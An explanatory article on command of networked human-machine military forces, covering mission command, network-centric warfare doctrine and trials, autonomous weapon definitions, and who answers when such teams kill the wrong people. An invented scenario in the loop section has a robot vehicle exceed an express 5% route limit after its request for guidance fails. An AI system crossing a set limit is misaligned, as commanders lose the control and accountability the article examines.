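# Command of networked human and machine teams in war, and who answers for what they do

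## What do command, control and a human-machine team mean?

Military command is the authority to decide what an armed force will do, together with the duty to answer for it. For most of history, commanders passed their orders down a chain of people. Since the 1990s, armed forces have connected soldiers, headquarters, sensors and weapons through shared information networks, a practice its advocates named network-centric warfare. They have since added software that sorts intelligence or proposes targets, and robots that move, and sometimes fire, with little human steering. A decision that one officer used to make may now pass through several people and machines. When such an arrangement kills the wrong people, somebody ought to explain why, but it is often hard to tell who, partly because soldiers, engineers and lawyers use the same words in different senses.

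### Command and control

Soldiers usually use "command and control", or C2, as a single term. Command means deciding what a force will do, and whoever holds command must answer for the decision. Control means directing, monitoring and correcting how people carry out the order. A brigadier who orders a battalion to take a bridge by dawn exercises command. Staff officers exercise control on the brigadier's behalf when they follow the battalion on a map, notice that it has drifted east and radio a correction.

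The Australian Defence Force's basic doctrine, *Command* (2024), divides command into five elements: responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) starts from this list to think about robots. The elements depend on one another, since nobody can fairly be responsible for a result without the power to bring it about. The Australian doctrine makes two further claims that matter a good deal when machines are involved. It holds that the authority to command is given to an individual, never to a group or an institution, and that command depends on acts only human beings can perform, however far technology advances.

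The formal definition of control is fairly narrow (authority over part of another organisation's activities, including responsibility for implementing orders). The doctrine places control closer to science than to art because so much of it concerns things that staff can measure, such as movement rates, fuel and the effects of weapons. This makes control much easier than command to hand to a machine.

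### Who holds the right to decide

A decision right is the recognised power to make a given decision, and a post, a person or a machine can hold it. The power must be recognised, so a technician who is merely able to launch a missile does not have the right to decide on a launch.

Hepworth and colleagues place forces on a range according to who holds the decision rights. In a fully centralised force, one person or a handful of people hold them all; in a fully decentralised force, everybody holds them equally. They find few institutions at either extreme, and most armies mix the two. The Australian Defence Force describes a similar range based on the style of orders. Under "prescriptive command", subordinates pass information up and follow detailed orders. This is slow, and it works badly when the enemy cuts the radio link, but the doctrine still recommends it where a miscalculation could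 be disastrous, and usually for offensive cyber operations.

One commander can use both styles in one battle. Before the attack on Hamel in northern France in 1918, Lieutenant General John Monash wanted to lead with tanks. His subordinates preferred a rolling artillery barrage with the infantry in front. Monash thought either would work and accepted their plan. He then controlled closely how it was carried out. He visited battalion commanders three levels below him to check that they understood their parts, and once the fighting began he allowed no departures from the plan. His corps overcame the German positions in 93 minutes.

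Mission command is towards the decentralised end. The superior states the purpose and the limits, and subordinates choose the means. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) traces it to the Prussian reforms that followed Napoleon's victory at Jena in 1806. The reformers had realised that a commander in the field often understood the battle better than the general staff did. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of that staff in 1857, argued that no plan was certain to hold past the first clash with the enemy's main force, so a superior should issue only the most essential orders. A German regulation of 1888 codified the approach, which Germans call *Auftragstaktik*. NATO now treats mission command as its overall command philosophy, though Hepworth and colleagues cite research showing that Western armies differ considerably in how they practise it.

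Such a force stays coordinated through the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose, method and desired end state. Subordinates follow it when the plan no longer fits the situation, and it also sets how far they may act on their own initiative.

An American Civil War order that the U.S. Army uses as a model shows how little such a statement needs to contain. On 4 April 1864 Ulysses S. Grant ordered William T. Sherman in a letter to move against Joseph Johnston's Confederate army, break it up, and get as far as he could into the enemy's interior, damaging its war resources as he went. Grant added that he would "leave you free to execute it in your own way" and asked only to see Sherman's plan. Sherman replied six days later with the plan and a promise to keep Johnston too busy to send troops elsewhere.

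Armies have since made that reply routine. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), mostly from the U.S. Army's research laboratory, describe two briefings that subordinates give their commander before an operation. In the first, subordinates restate the mission and the intent in their own words, and in the second they explain in detail how they plan to proceed. The commander can catch a misunderstanding in either briefing.

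The U.S. Army holds that a commander can delegate authority but not responsibility. If a colonel delegates authority to a captain, the captain answers to the colonel for its use, and the colonel still answers to the general for everything the captain does.

### People and machines in one team

A mixed team consists of people and machines working on one military task, with decisions divided among them. The machines may be robots or software without a body.

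Many specialists would find this use of "team" too broad. In *What, Why and When?*, a study from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto (2024) complain that the field has never agreed on what a human-machine team is. They cite a 2018 British defence ministry paper that describes teaming as the effective integration of people, artificial intelligence and robotics into warfighting systems. By that standard, they note, a soldier flying a drone with image-recognition software is already part of a team. They would reserve the word for machines that communicate in both directions, shift tasks with their human partners as circumstances change, and share a picture of the situation. They rank all other machines lower on a scale from tool to collaborator to teammate. They place Project Maven, the Pentagon's software for flagging objects in surveillance footage, between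 tool and collaborator. The "loyal wingman", an uncrewed aircraft that flies alongside a piloted one, ranks higher but is still not a teammate.

Their objection is a good one for anyone designing such systems. But the broad sense is more useful for working out who answers for a death, because a tool can shape a decision as much as a teammate can. We can distinguish three kinds of team by which decisions the machine takes over.

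A remote-controlled robot extends the reach of its human operator, who makes every choice about where it goes and what it does. Hepworth and colleagues note that most military robots still work this way.

A decision-support system, such as Maven, gathers, ranks or recommends, and leaves the formal decision to a person. Some of these systems only merge many sensor feeds into one map, without recommending anything, but Hepworth and colleagues observe that even these influence what a commander thinks and therefore decides.

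An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once somebody has activated it, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This definition is based on the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The 2012 original, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted when it appeared, used the phrase "without further intervention by a human operator"; the 2023 revision changed "a human operator" to "an operator". The directive's definition is the most widely cited, but the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the U.S. Congress, finds no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons in international forums. Without an agreed definition, China could publicly back a ban on such weapons in 2018 while defining them by criteria that Hepworth and colleagues judge technically and logically implausible. The American definition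 may also change. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that.

The three kinds describe functions, and one machine can combine them. Rickli and colleagues use a drone as their example. A soldier steers it, so in flight it is a remote-controlled robot. Its software picks out possible targets and the soldier or an artillery crew decides whether to fire, so for targeting it is decision support. If an update let the software choose a target and release the payload by itself, the same drone would become an autonomous weapon.

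### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and officials often describe the human role by its position relative to a "loop", the repeated cycle of observing, deciding and acting. A person is *in* the loop if the machine stops and waits for approval before it acts. A person is *on* the loop if the machine acts by itself while someone watches and can stop it. A person is *out of* the loop if nobody can intervene between activation and effect. The American definition of an autonomous weapon covers both on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop systems, because even a supervised machine can act without the supervisor stepping in.

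Each label describes a single moment, and the one that applies can change several times within an hour. Hepworth and colleagues tell an invented story that illustrates this, although they wrote it to make a different point. A commander under fire orders a robot vehicle to carry an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The vehicle's software offers three routes and the commander picks one (in the loop). The order allows small deviations, but the vehicle must report back with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the travel time. On the way it slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2–3%, and sends a message to the commander, who does not object (on the loop). Then a fallen tree blocks the track. The only detour adds 7%, the vehicle's request for guidance does not get through, and it takes the detour anyway (out of the loop). The commander learns of the detour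 partway along and approves it.

Hepworth and colleagues see this as mission command working as it should, with the machine using its initiative to serve the commander's intent. The machine also crossed an express limit, and the approval arrived too late to prevent that. Both descriptions are accurate, and giving the whole mission a label such as "human on the loop" would hide the difference between them.

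The loop also leaves out most of the people who shaped the result. Before the vehicle moved, someone wrote the rule for what it does when the radio fails, and others tested the vehicle and certified it for this sort of task. People do the same work for weapons, and officials also draw up rules of engagement, while intelligence staff decide what counts as a target. CSIS extends this idea by proposing that governments treat the whole kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system itself.

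Having a person in the loop who makes the decision on paper guarantees little about the quality of that decision. Meaningful human control is the principle that people must keep enough understanding of a weapon, and enough power over it, to answer for its effects. Madison and colleagues restate a common premise in the debate over this principle, which is that someone who presses a button because a screen prompts it, without understanding what is going on, does not exercise acceptable control.

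### Responsibility, accountability and liability

People use these three words almost interchangeably after a disaster, but a single event can show how they differ. In 2017 American forces raided an Al Qaeda target in Yemen. One serviceman died, others were wounded, the force lost an aircraft, and the raid caused between four and twelve civilian casualties. On 9 March General Joseph Votel, who led U.S. Central Command, the headquarters for operations in the region, testified about the raid to the Senate Armed Services Committee. The Australian Defence Force presents his testimony to its officers as an example to follow.

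Votel's responsibility was a duty he had before anyone boarded an aircraft. As commander of the region, he had to ensure that operations there were sound and lawful. He described it this way himself when he accepted responsibility for what his forces did and failed to do.

Accountability is the duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge and sanction it. Votel met this duty by going before the senators and describing the losses. The Australian Defence Force defines accountability slightly differently, as accepting the outcomes of action or inaction, and holds commanders accountable regardless of their personal knowledge or fault. Acceptance is honourable, but it has few consequences for commanders if nobody can question them further or impose a penalty. The doctrine lists serious penalties: removal from command, court martial, dismissal and even trial in an international court.

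Legal liability is narrower again. It arises when a court can attach a legal consequence to a person's conduct under a specific rule, which sets out what a prosecutor or claimant must prove. A general can therefore be responsible for a failed raid, and give a full account of it, without being legally liable. Votel did not concede a crime in his statement, and civilian deaths in a raid do not by themselves establish one. Under the Australian criminal code, for instance, a commander is liable for subordinates' breaches of the law of armed conflict only if the commander knew of the breach or was reckless about it, and then failed to take reasonable steps to prevent, repress or report it. Lawyers call this form of liability command responsibility.

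Votel could answer for the operation because the chain of command had made him responsible for it before it began. Suppose instead that software had ranked the possible targets, an analyst in another country had passed the top one along, a second program had proposed the timing, and an officer with two minutes to decide had approved the plan. Hepworth and colleagues would reply that a chain of human decisions always leads up to the use of a machine, so a chain of responsibility always exists. It does, but listing everyone who contributed does not settle which of them must answer for the choice of target. Delegation between people works because both the superior and the subordinate can be questioned and punished, and no one can question or punish a ranking program. Madison and colleagues see the same danger in software that only recommends, because oversight and moral responsibility may weaken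 unintentionally as decisions spread across networks of people and machines. A decision in a mixed network may belong to several people or to nobody in particular, rather than to one named person who must answer for it, as in a hierarchy.

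## What did network-centric warfare promise, and what did it deliver?

American officers and defence officials developed the doctrine of network-centric warfare between about 1996 and 2003. They usually claimed both that a force with better communications beats a force with worse ones, and that such a force needs much less direction from above, because units that share a picture of the battle can coordinate directly with each other, which they called self-synchronisation. Only the claim about self-synchronisation changes who makes the decisions, and it has much less evidence behind it than the claim about communications.

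### From a "system of systems" to "power to the edge"

The American armed services bought their radars, radios and missiles through separate programmes. In *The Emerging U.S. System-of-Systems*, Owens (1996), an admiral and vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that these purchases were adding up, partly by luck, to a single "system of systems". He sorted the equipment into sensors that find things, computers and communications that turn the findings into missions, and precise weapons that carry the missions out. A force that joined all three could pick the right unit for a target, see at once what a strike had done, and strike again before the enemy reacted. Luttwak, a military strategist, points out that Marshal Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff in the Brezhnev years, had already advocated much the same thing as a "Reconnaissance-Strike System", but lacked the computers.

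Owens left the power to decide with headquarters. In his scheme, computers and communications produce the forces' "missions and assignments", which headquarters had always issued. A general with better sensors might well use them to control subordinates more closely.

In January 1998, Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka, a technical adviser to the Joint Staff, argued for decentralizing command in the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*. A force usually acts, stops, reports upwards and waits for its next orders, wasting fighting power at every pause. Advocates of network-centric warfare thought that a shared, nearly live picture of the battlefield would remove the need to pause, so units could keep acting, with decisions made at the lowest practical level. They called this gain "speed of command".

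Alberts, Garstka and Stein's book *Network Centric Warfare* followed in 1999. It drew on case studies of businesses that had used information technology to track stock and customers. In their account, everything begins with "infostructure", meaning the network and the information on it. They were fairly careful about the benefits they promised. Their definition, quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Network-centric warfare 21st century*, includes self-synchronization among the benefits, but only "a degree" of it.

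David Alberts and Richard Hayes were less careful in *Power to the Edge* (2003), which they wrote at the request of John Stenbit, the Pentagon official in charge of networks. The "edge" is where an organisation meets the world it is trying to affect, which in an army means the patrol or the tank crew. Alberts and Hayes thought the Pentagon was mostly fitting better electronics to the old hierarchy, and that this would lead to a dead end. They wanted to change command itself, so that commanders would set the purpose, share out resources and write the rules of engagement, and coordination between units would emerge without anyone imposing it.

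They knew from history that looser control had not always been better, and they described six approaches that successful armed forces had used in the twentieth century. Soviet headquarters in the Second World War issued detailed orders on a fixed schedule, partly because their communications were poor and partly because Stalin wanted to make the important decisions. The U.S. Air Force still planned air operations in a similar way in 2003, on a 72-hour cycle. British officers in NATO wrote orders about a third as long as their American counterparts did, with fewer deadlines and restrictions. The German army, early in the Second World War, gave its corps commanders almost complete freedom. The best approach depended on how fast the front moved, how well communications worked, and how competent and inventive the subordinates were.

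Alberts and Hayes then argued that the information age had changed these conditions so much that the United States had to move power to the edge. They may have been right about the change, but by their own account the loose approach works only where the communications and the people are good enough, and they were predicting that both would be.

### The four tenets and the decisions they move

A Pentagon report to Congress in 2001 set out the reasoning as four tenets, which AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, quotes. In slightly plainer words:

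1. A well-networked force shares information better.
2. Sharing and collaboration improve the information and give everyone a shared awareness of the situation.
3. Shared awareness lets units collaborate and synchronise themselves, and it speeds up command.
4. All this dramatically increases mission effectiveness.

Each tenet is supposed to bring about the next. For example, two infantry companies might be advancing on opposite sides of a river when one sees an enemy column heading for a ford. In a conventional force, that company would report the column to headquarters, a staff officer would compare the report with others, and the commander would order the second company to block the ford.

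The network changes who can learn about the column. Intelligence staff used to decide what each unit needed and send it out. Stenbit wanted units to search for information and fetch what they judged useful, and *Power to the Edge* proposed the same. The second company's captain therefore decides what the company needs, as the staff used to, but also has to sort through everything on the network, possibly under fire.

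A shared picture shifts the power to interpret the battle from commanders toward their subordinates. Alberts and Hayes observe that commanders used to form an understanding of the battle and pass on the parts their subordinates needed. In the networked force, the second captain can see the column on a screen and conclude, without waiting for the colonel, that it threatens both companies.

Self-synchronisation moves the power to assign tasks. The second captain sends troops to the ford and tells the first captain, and neither asks permission. Headquarters also used to draw boundaries between units to keep them from getting in each other's way or shooting at each other. Alberts and Hayes would remove many of these restrictions once the information was good enough to replace them. The senior commander still sets the purpose, the resources and the rules of engagement. Those in the middle lose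 most, since an edge organisation often needs fewer managers to enforce restrictions.

The last tenet moves no decision to anyone. It is a forecast that the force will do better as a result.

Alberts and Hayes name four conditions for self-organisation: shared awareness, a common understanding of the purpose, professional competence, and trust. They think Nelson's fleet, which had no data network, met all four at Trafalgar. A network can supply much of the shared awareness and may help people understand the purpose, but it will not make a poor captain competent.

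In 2005, Lambert and Scholz, scientists at the Australian defence department's research organisation, set out the case for and against the doctrine in *A Dialectic for Network Centric Warfare*. They use a small board game to show the value of coordination. The two sides, Light and Dark, each have a bomber, a fighter and a target to protect, and each side moves one piece at a time. If Light runs its attack and its defence as separate operations, both targets are destroyed and Light also loses its bomber, so Dark comes out ahead. If Light instead moves its fighter to a square between the two operations, the fighter can either shoot down Dark's bomber or protect Light's, and either choice forces a draw.

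The game shows that two operations can do better together than apart, but a single player moves all of Light's pieces. A headquarters with a good view of the board could give the fighter the same instruction, so the example is a reason to coordinate, but not to take coordination away from headquarters. Lambert and Scholz themselves say that success in such cases has historically depended on additional people to coordinate.

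### The Australian and British versions

The Australian Defence Force adopted five tenets. Three cover roughly the same ground as the American four. The other two are that professional mastery is essential and that mission command will remain effective. Lambert and Scholz welcome both additions because the American list leaves people out. A reader of that list could conclude that a force only needs to buy the network for the benefits to follow.

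They trace the difference to what each country wanted. The American services had often fought alongside each other with little coordination, and after several failed operations in the 1970s and 1980s Congress passed the Goldwater-Nichols Act to make them cooperate. Reformers saw the network as a way to remove the remaining barriers between them. The Australian services were smaller and already worked together more closely, so Australians tended to regard the network as useful equipment and saw no need for a cultural transformation. Aldo Borgu of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute even warned that if each service made its systems compatible with American ones, it might work better with its American counterpart than with the other two Australian services.

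The British Ministry of Defence planned to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons much as the Americans proposed, but it called its version "network-enabled capability", a name that gives the network a supporting role. The ministry summed up its aim as "right information, right place, right time – and not too much". Some of the experiments below suggest that the warning about too much information was sensible.

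Lambert and Scholz argue that mission command and self-synchronisation conflict, although both give junior officers more freedom. Under mission command, each layer breaks its task into smaller ones and hands them down, so authority still runs from top to bottom. If people at the bottom find that the plan is unworkable once they fill in the details, the correction has to go back up through every layer. Self-synchronising units would agree the change between themselves. An army that adopts both ideas has to decide what happens when two captains agree on a change that their colonel has not approved.

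### What the trials found

The best data on the effects of networking come from fighter aircraft. In the mid-1990s the U.S. Air Force flew more than 12,000 sorties in mock air battles. Some F-15 pilots had only voice radio. Others also had Link 16, a data link that displays the positions of friendly and hostile aircraft picked up by other aircraft's radars. Daniel Gonzales and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, analysed the trials in 2005. With voice alone, the F-15s shot down 3.10 opponents for each aircraft they lost by day, and 3.62 by night. With Link 16 the ratios were 8.11 and 9.40, both about 2.6 times as high.

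That is a big effect in a big trial, and good evidence that sharing information can make a force more effective. It is weaker evidence for self-synchronisation, because the Air Force varied the equipment but did not change the chain of command. The pilots were also highly trained and doing a familiar job in small groups, so it is hard to know how much of the gain would carry over to a division of 15,000 soldiers with many different jobs.

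Alberts and Hayes had little direct evidence that flat organisations beat hierarchies. They cited Kathleen Carley and colleagues, who removed the leaders from simulated organisations and found a decentralised network harder to disrupt than a centralised hierarchy. This is useful evidence about surviving the loss of leaders, but it does not show that the decentralised network makes better decisions when no one has been removed. Alberts and Hayes acknowledged that a rigorous comparison would have to wait until somebody had tried the new forms of command in experiments and operations.

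Researchers at the University of Melbourne tested some of the doctrine's assumptions on command teams. Lambert and Scholz summarise four ways in which more turned out to be worse:

- People who received more detailed information could become overloaded without noticing.
- People who knew that a source was only partly reliable could ignore it even when it was right.
- People sought more direct control than their understanding of the situation could support.
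- People communicated so much that they created bottlenecks, and then understood less of what was going on.

Lambert and Scholz give no figures, so these findings show that the failures can happen but not how often. The third finding challenges the expectation that a network will decentralise command by itself. A link that lets a captain see the general's map also lets the general see the captain's, and the general may be tempted to direct the captain from a distance.

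In 2002 the Pentagon ran Millennium Challenge, a much larger event that was part exercise and part experiment, and that should have tested the doctrine against an enemy who fought back. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general who commanded the enemy side, attacked in a way the organisers had not expected and sank much of the American fleet in the simulation. The organisers stopped the event, restored the fleet and restricted what the enemy could do from then on. Alberts and Hayes discuss the episode in *Power to the Edge* and conclude that exercises are a poor place for real experiments, because their organisers want the training to go ahead as planned. They are probably right, but the reset removed a chance to test Owens's 1996 prediction that a networked force would learn and adapt faster than a clever opponent.

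### Iraq in 2003

The 2003 invasion of Iraq was the doctrine's first large war, and senior officials were delighted. Vice President Richard Cheney said that American forces had achieved a far harder objective than in the 1991 Gulf War with less than half the ground forces and two-thirds of the aircraft. In 1991 planners had often needed two days to get a photograph of a target, confirm its coordinates and send the mission to a bomber crew. In 2003 they could send pictures and coordinates to aircraft already in flight. Lieutenant General Harry Raduege, who ran the Pentagon's communications agency, said that more than 500,000 troops had shared 100 megabits per second in 1991, while about 350,000 shared more than 3,000 in 2003. That is roughly 40 times as much per person.

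Cebrowski, by then director of the Pentagon's Office of Force Transformation, called the progress in Afghanistan and Iraq "most encouraging" in his foreword to the office's *The Implementation of Network-Centric Warfare*. But we cannot judge from a quick victory how much the network contributed, because the Iraqi army of 2003 had been through a lost war and twelve years of sanctions, and the Americans had better weapons and training as well as better communications.

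David Talbot's 2004 account of a battle in Iraq, published in *Technology Review*, shows what front-line troops knew about the enemy. On 2 April 2003 an American armoured battalion under Lieutenant Colonel Ernest Marcone seized a bridge over the Euphrates, code-named Objective Peach, about 30 kilometres southwest of Baghdad. Marcone had about 1,000 soldiers, 30 tanks and 14 Bradley fighting vehicles. That night he received one useful intercept, which reported a single Iraqi brigade moving south from the airport. Early the next morning three brigades attacked him from three directions, with 25 to 30 tanks, 70 to 80 armoured personnel carriers and 5,000 to 10,000 soldiers. Marcone told Talbot that no sensor or network had warned him of an attack on this scale.

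His battalion held the bridge with training, armour and local decisions. It largely lacked the shared picture of the battlefield that was supposed to make local decisions work.

Walter Perry, who studied the campaign for RAND, described the same pattern to Talbot, so the evidence doesn't rest on one officer's account alone. Headquarters at division level and above could see the battlefield fairly well. Army commanders at the front said their awareness of the enemy had been terrible, in part because fast-moving units outran the radio relays that carried large amounts of data. They tracked friendly vehicles much better, because those vehicles carried transmitters that reported their positions to them, and enemy vehicles did not.

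This is a serious problem for the tenets, because the network worked best for the people who were supposed to delegate decisions and worst for those who were supposed to make them. If a colonel at the front knows less about the enemy than a general at the rear, that is an argument for leaving more decisions with the general.

Advocates could reply that this was a temporary shortage of equipment. Stenbit had written in 2003 that technology would "eliminate the constraint of bandwidth" within the coming decade. The U.S. Army tried to build the missing equipment through a programme called Future Combat Systems, which was to connect its vehicles, sensors and soldiers in a network that would form and repair itself. In April 2008 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that the difficulty of scaling up the network was a major risk. The Pentagon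 cancelled the programme in 2009.

### The critics and the replies

Soon after the 1998 article appeared, the Marine colonel Hammes objected in *War Isn't A Rational Business* that Cebrowski and Garstka had used studies of companies to support a claim that information systems would dominate war. The business analogy leaves out enemy interference. A retailer's competitors want its customers, but they do not normally jam its radios or send it false orders. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in May 2003 that soldiers who had come to depend on satellite data would have little to fall back on if an enemy knocked out the satellites' signals.

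Owens had answered several objections of this kind in advance. He expected the network to contain enough duplication to degrade gradually instead of collapsing, and he thought the technology was becoming harder to corrupt. He also denied that his system offered omniscience, and argued that a force needed only a clearer view than its opponent had. This is a good reply, and much easier to defend than his claim four years later that technology could now give a commander "an omniscient view of the battlefield".

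Giffin and Reid, whose papers Lambert and Scholz quote at length, argued that the doctrine relied on inductivism, the belief that people arrive at the truth by accumulating observations. The philosopher David Hume showed in 1748 that this belief is logically mistaken, since no number of past observations guarantees the next one. Giffin and Reid preferred Karl Popper's account, in which people make a guess and then look for facts that would refute it. On this view, a thousand sensors can help a commander test the idea that the enemy is retreating, but more data will not by itself produce the right idea to test.

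Lambert and Scholz replied that the doctrine doesn't have to rest on a theory of knowledge, and that Popper says a lot about refuting guesses but very little about where guesses come from. Both points are fair as philosophy, but neither is much help to someone who has to work out what a crowded screen means. Lambert and Scholz more or less concede this in the next part of their paper, "False Dreams", which goes through the tenets one at a time.

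One objection to the promise of a shared picture is that people can look at the same facts and reasonably disagree. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, as the film *Thirteen Days* reconstructs it, Admiral George Anderson saw Soviet ships approaching a blockade and followed the procedure, which was to fire warning star shells. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara saw the encounter as communication between Khrushchev and Kennedy, and ordered the navy not to fire. They disagreed even though neither had misread the radar. Incomplete information also causes disagreement, because two officers may fill the same gap with opposite assumptions and each form a consistent story. A headquarters could force agreement by sending everyone one approved picture, but everyone would then share any mistake in it.

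They also defend hierarchy because it needs few links and few layers. A chain of command joins N people with only N − 1 links, and the number of layers grows slowly, roughly with the logarithm of N. If each leader directs six people, four layers below the commander can hold more than 1,500 people. Connecting 1,000 people directly to one another would take 499,500 links. Nobody proposes connecting every soldier to every other, but somebody has to decide who talks to whom, and the tenets include no method for doing so.

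The sharpest disagreement is about when self-synchronisation works. Alberts and Hayes concede that hierarchies perform very well at familiar tasks, but recommend edge organisations for unfamiliar ones because they draw on more people's knowledge. Lambert and Scholz think self-synchronisation is most likely to break down in unfamiliar cases. They imagine four situations in a fictional country. A relief flight follows standard procedures and an evacuation of civilians follows a plan, so units can predict what others will do and fit in with them. Special forces who land amid civil unrest have to probe before they know what is happening. If a bus full of evacuees crashes, the soldiers on board have to act before they understand much. In the last two cases, people can still act sensibly on the spot, but they often cannot predict enough to coordinate with distant units towards the original goal.

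Objective Peach fits this description reasonably well, since a surprised battalion fought competently with little help from the wider picture of the battlefield. But one battle is weak evidence, and neither pair of authors had an experiment that would settle the matter. Lambert and Scholz then proposed an alternative, Ubiquitous Command and Control, which would use computers to make decision-makers available throughout the force.

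### Who answers for a self-synchronised action?

Owens wrote nothing in his 1996 paper about who would answer for decisions. He hardly needed to, because headquarters would still be making them.

Alberts and Hayes addressed accountability directly. They wrote that in the information age, command is no longer the sole responsibility of any one person. The 1999 book had used the term "commander's intent", but by 2001 Alberts and his co-authors were writing "command intent", which need not belong to any particular commander. Alberts and Hayes acknowledged that some readers worried that if no one was in charge, no one would be accountable, and replied that "nothing is further from the truth". They thought accountability would become easier because everyone would better understand the purpose, the rules and the situation, so it would be harder for anyone to plead ignorance.

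They also had a decent argument about current practice. The single commander at the top of a hierarchy was already partly a fiction. In Somalia in the 1990s, the commander of the American joint task force did not command all the special forces operating there. Coalitions often have no overall commander, and naming someone commander does not give that person any real influence, though it sometimes gives others somebody to blame.

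Their answer is most convincing as a claim about evidence. An investigator could learn a lot from a network that records who saw what, and when, but not whose job it was to get the decision right. Suppose the column at the ford turns out to be refugees travelling in old army trucks. The first company labelled it as hostile, and everyone saw that label on the shared picture. The second company trusted the label and opened fire. The brigade commander had told everyone to stop the enemy from crossing the river but gave no order about this column.

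Alberts and Hayes held that people who exercise command are responsible for creating the right conditions, watching the situation and adjusting the conditions when necessary. They also thought it unfair to hold people accountable for things they cannot control, and they described control in an edge organisation as emerging from the behaviour of many independent units. Together, these claims give the brigade commander a fairly good defence. The commander can say that the conditions were reasonable and that the outcome emerged from the units' behaviour, and the captains can say that they did their jobs as well as the shared picture allowed.

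The U.S. Army's rule that commanders may delegate authority but never responsibility would rule out the brigade commander's defence, as would the Australian principle that authority to command goes to an individual, not a group. Both rules depend on someone having delegated the decision or held command over it. That is easy to establish when a colonel gives a captain a task, but harder when two captains come up with the task themselves.

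Alberts and Hayes acknowledged that norms for judging such cases did not yet exist and would take time and experience to develop. Until then, they asked for common sense and a standard of reasonableness. A superior or a court could apply that standard to each captain separately and might reasonably clear both.

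## How have machines been given a share in command?

Units that coordinate among themselves need a way to decide who does what, and the tenets of network-centric warfare did not include one. Since the late 1990s, several designers have proposed that software should decide. Their designs differ in who may issue a task, who may refuse it and who may override a refusal. Under an Australian design called Ubiquitous Command and Control, machines may sometimes do all three. American researchers who developed "mosaic warfare" leave the choice of task and the final approval to a person, and give software most of the work in between. Nobody has built either design at full scale. The software that armed forces have bought has less formal power, but American forces used it to help strike thousands of targets in 2026.

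### A command component on every platform

Dale Lambert proposed Ubiquitous Command and Control in 1999 and developed it with Jason Scholz in papers of 2005 and 2007. Every ship, aircraft, vehicle and missile would carry its own command and control component, mostly software. A headquarters is a prime target for precision missiles, and a spare only protects against the loss of the first. If every platform can take over some of the work, command gets slightly worse after each hit but continues. Lambert and Scholz claim that, in principle, an enemy would have to defeat every platform to defeat the command system.

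An army needs years to train a staff officer, but because software is easy to copy, it could load the same planning program onto 200 vehicles fairly quickly. Lambert and Scholz want the components to be similar enough to communicate, but not identical. A platform might go along with the majority view that a contact is hostile while keeping a record of the evidence against that view, in case the majority is wrong.

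Each decision-maker, human or machine, can *ask* others for information, *tell* them what it knows, *command* them by passing them a task, and *obey* by accepting one. A drone that is about to lose sight of a convoy could therefore command a frigate to search for it with radar. The frigate might have two other requests for the same radar, and a person or machine on board would have to combine the requests or choose among them. Lambert and Scholz call this the problem of "command fusion". A conventional hierarchy mostly avoids it by giving each unit one superior.

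They also replace mission command, in which a superior sets the purpose, with "mission agreement", in which a purpose can start anywhere, including at the front, and spread inwards if enough others support it. Part of their argument is that a superior who divides a job into M separate tasks tends to ignore how those tasks affect one another, although M tasks can combine in 2^M ways, which is 32 for five tasks and 1,024 for ten. Subordinates then have to rediscover the important connections by sending messages across the hierarchy. This is a fair criticism of plans that treat tasks as separate, but letting everyone negotiate does not reduce the number of combinations and only spreads the work of noticing the ones that matter.

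In an army, a superior normally grants authority, and responsibility comes with it. For machines, Lambert and Scholz put competence first, then responsibility, then authority. A machine makes agreements about things it can do well, those agreements give it responsibilities, and its authority depends on the role it has taken on, not on rank. They would let the benefit to the whole system override military rank when the two conflict, although they add that a force could choose to give priority to requests from senior people.

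They take the philosophical basis for this from Scott Shapiro, who in 2000 compared authority to arbitration. People who accept an arbitrator have a reason to obey rulings they dislike, because doing so gets others to obey the rulings they like. Their practical model is eBay, where strangers trade on a large scale without anyone in command, and customer ratings steer buyers away from dishonest sellers. The comparison works less well for a force that kills people, because the people most likely to suffer from a bad military agreement are outside the network and may be dead, so they can't leave a bad rating as a cheated eBay buyer can.

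### Bidding for a task

Lambert and Scholz list several protocols, or sets of rules for exchanging messages, that people and machines could use to reach agreements. The simplest is the contract net, which the computer scientist Reid Smith published in 1980. One team member announces a task, others bid for it, and the first awards it to the best bidder.

Suppose that a captain needs someone to watch a road junction and three uncrewed vehicles are within range. Software on each vehicle estimates its percentage chance of spotting a truck at the junction, how many minutes it needs to get there, and how much harm it would do by leaving its present job, on a scale from 0 to 100. The score is the chance minus the minutes minus the harm. (All the numbers are invented.)

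| Vehicle | Chance of spotting a truck | Minutes to arrive | Harm from leaving present job | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A, guarding a platoon | 90 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Drone B, watching a bridge | 85 | 15 | 25 | 45 |
| Ground robot C, idle | 75 | 20 | 0 | 55 |

Robot C wins and drives to the junction. If the formula's programmer had counted harm at half its value, drone A would have scored 65, drone B 57.5 and robot C still 55. Drone A would then have left for the junction and the platoon would have lost its lookout, even though the battlefield and the captain's order were the same.

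The captain decided that the junction needed watching. The vehicles' software estimated the drawbacks, and the captain's software picked the highest score. But the programmer had decided, possibly years earlier and without this platoon in mind, how much a platoon's safety was worth compared with a better view of a road. Nobody had given the programmer recognised authority to decide whether the platoon kept its lookout. An investigator could work this out afterwards if someone had kept the formula as well as the messages.

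Lambert and Scholz add their own legal agreement protocol, which copies the steps of contract law. After the captain's request, robot C sends a non-binding proposal. If the captain likes it, the captain invites C to make a formal offer, which C can revoke until the captain accepts. Acceptance binds both sides, and whichever breaks the agreement is liable for damages.

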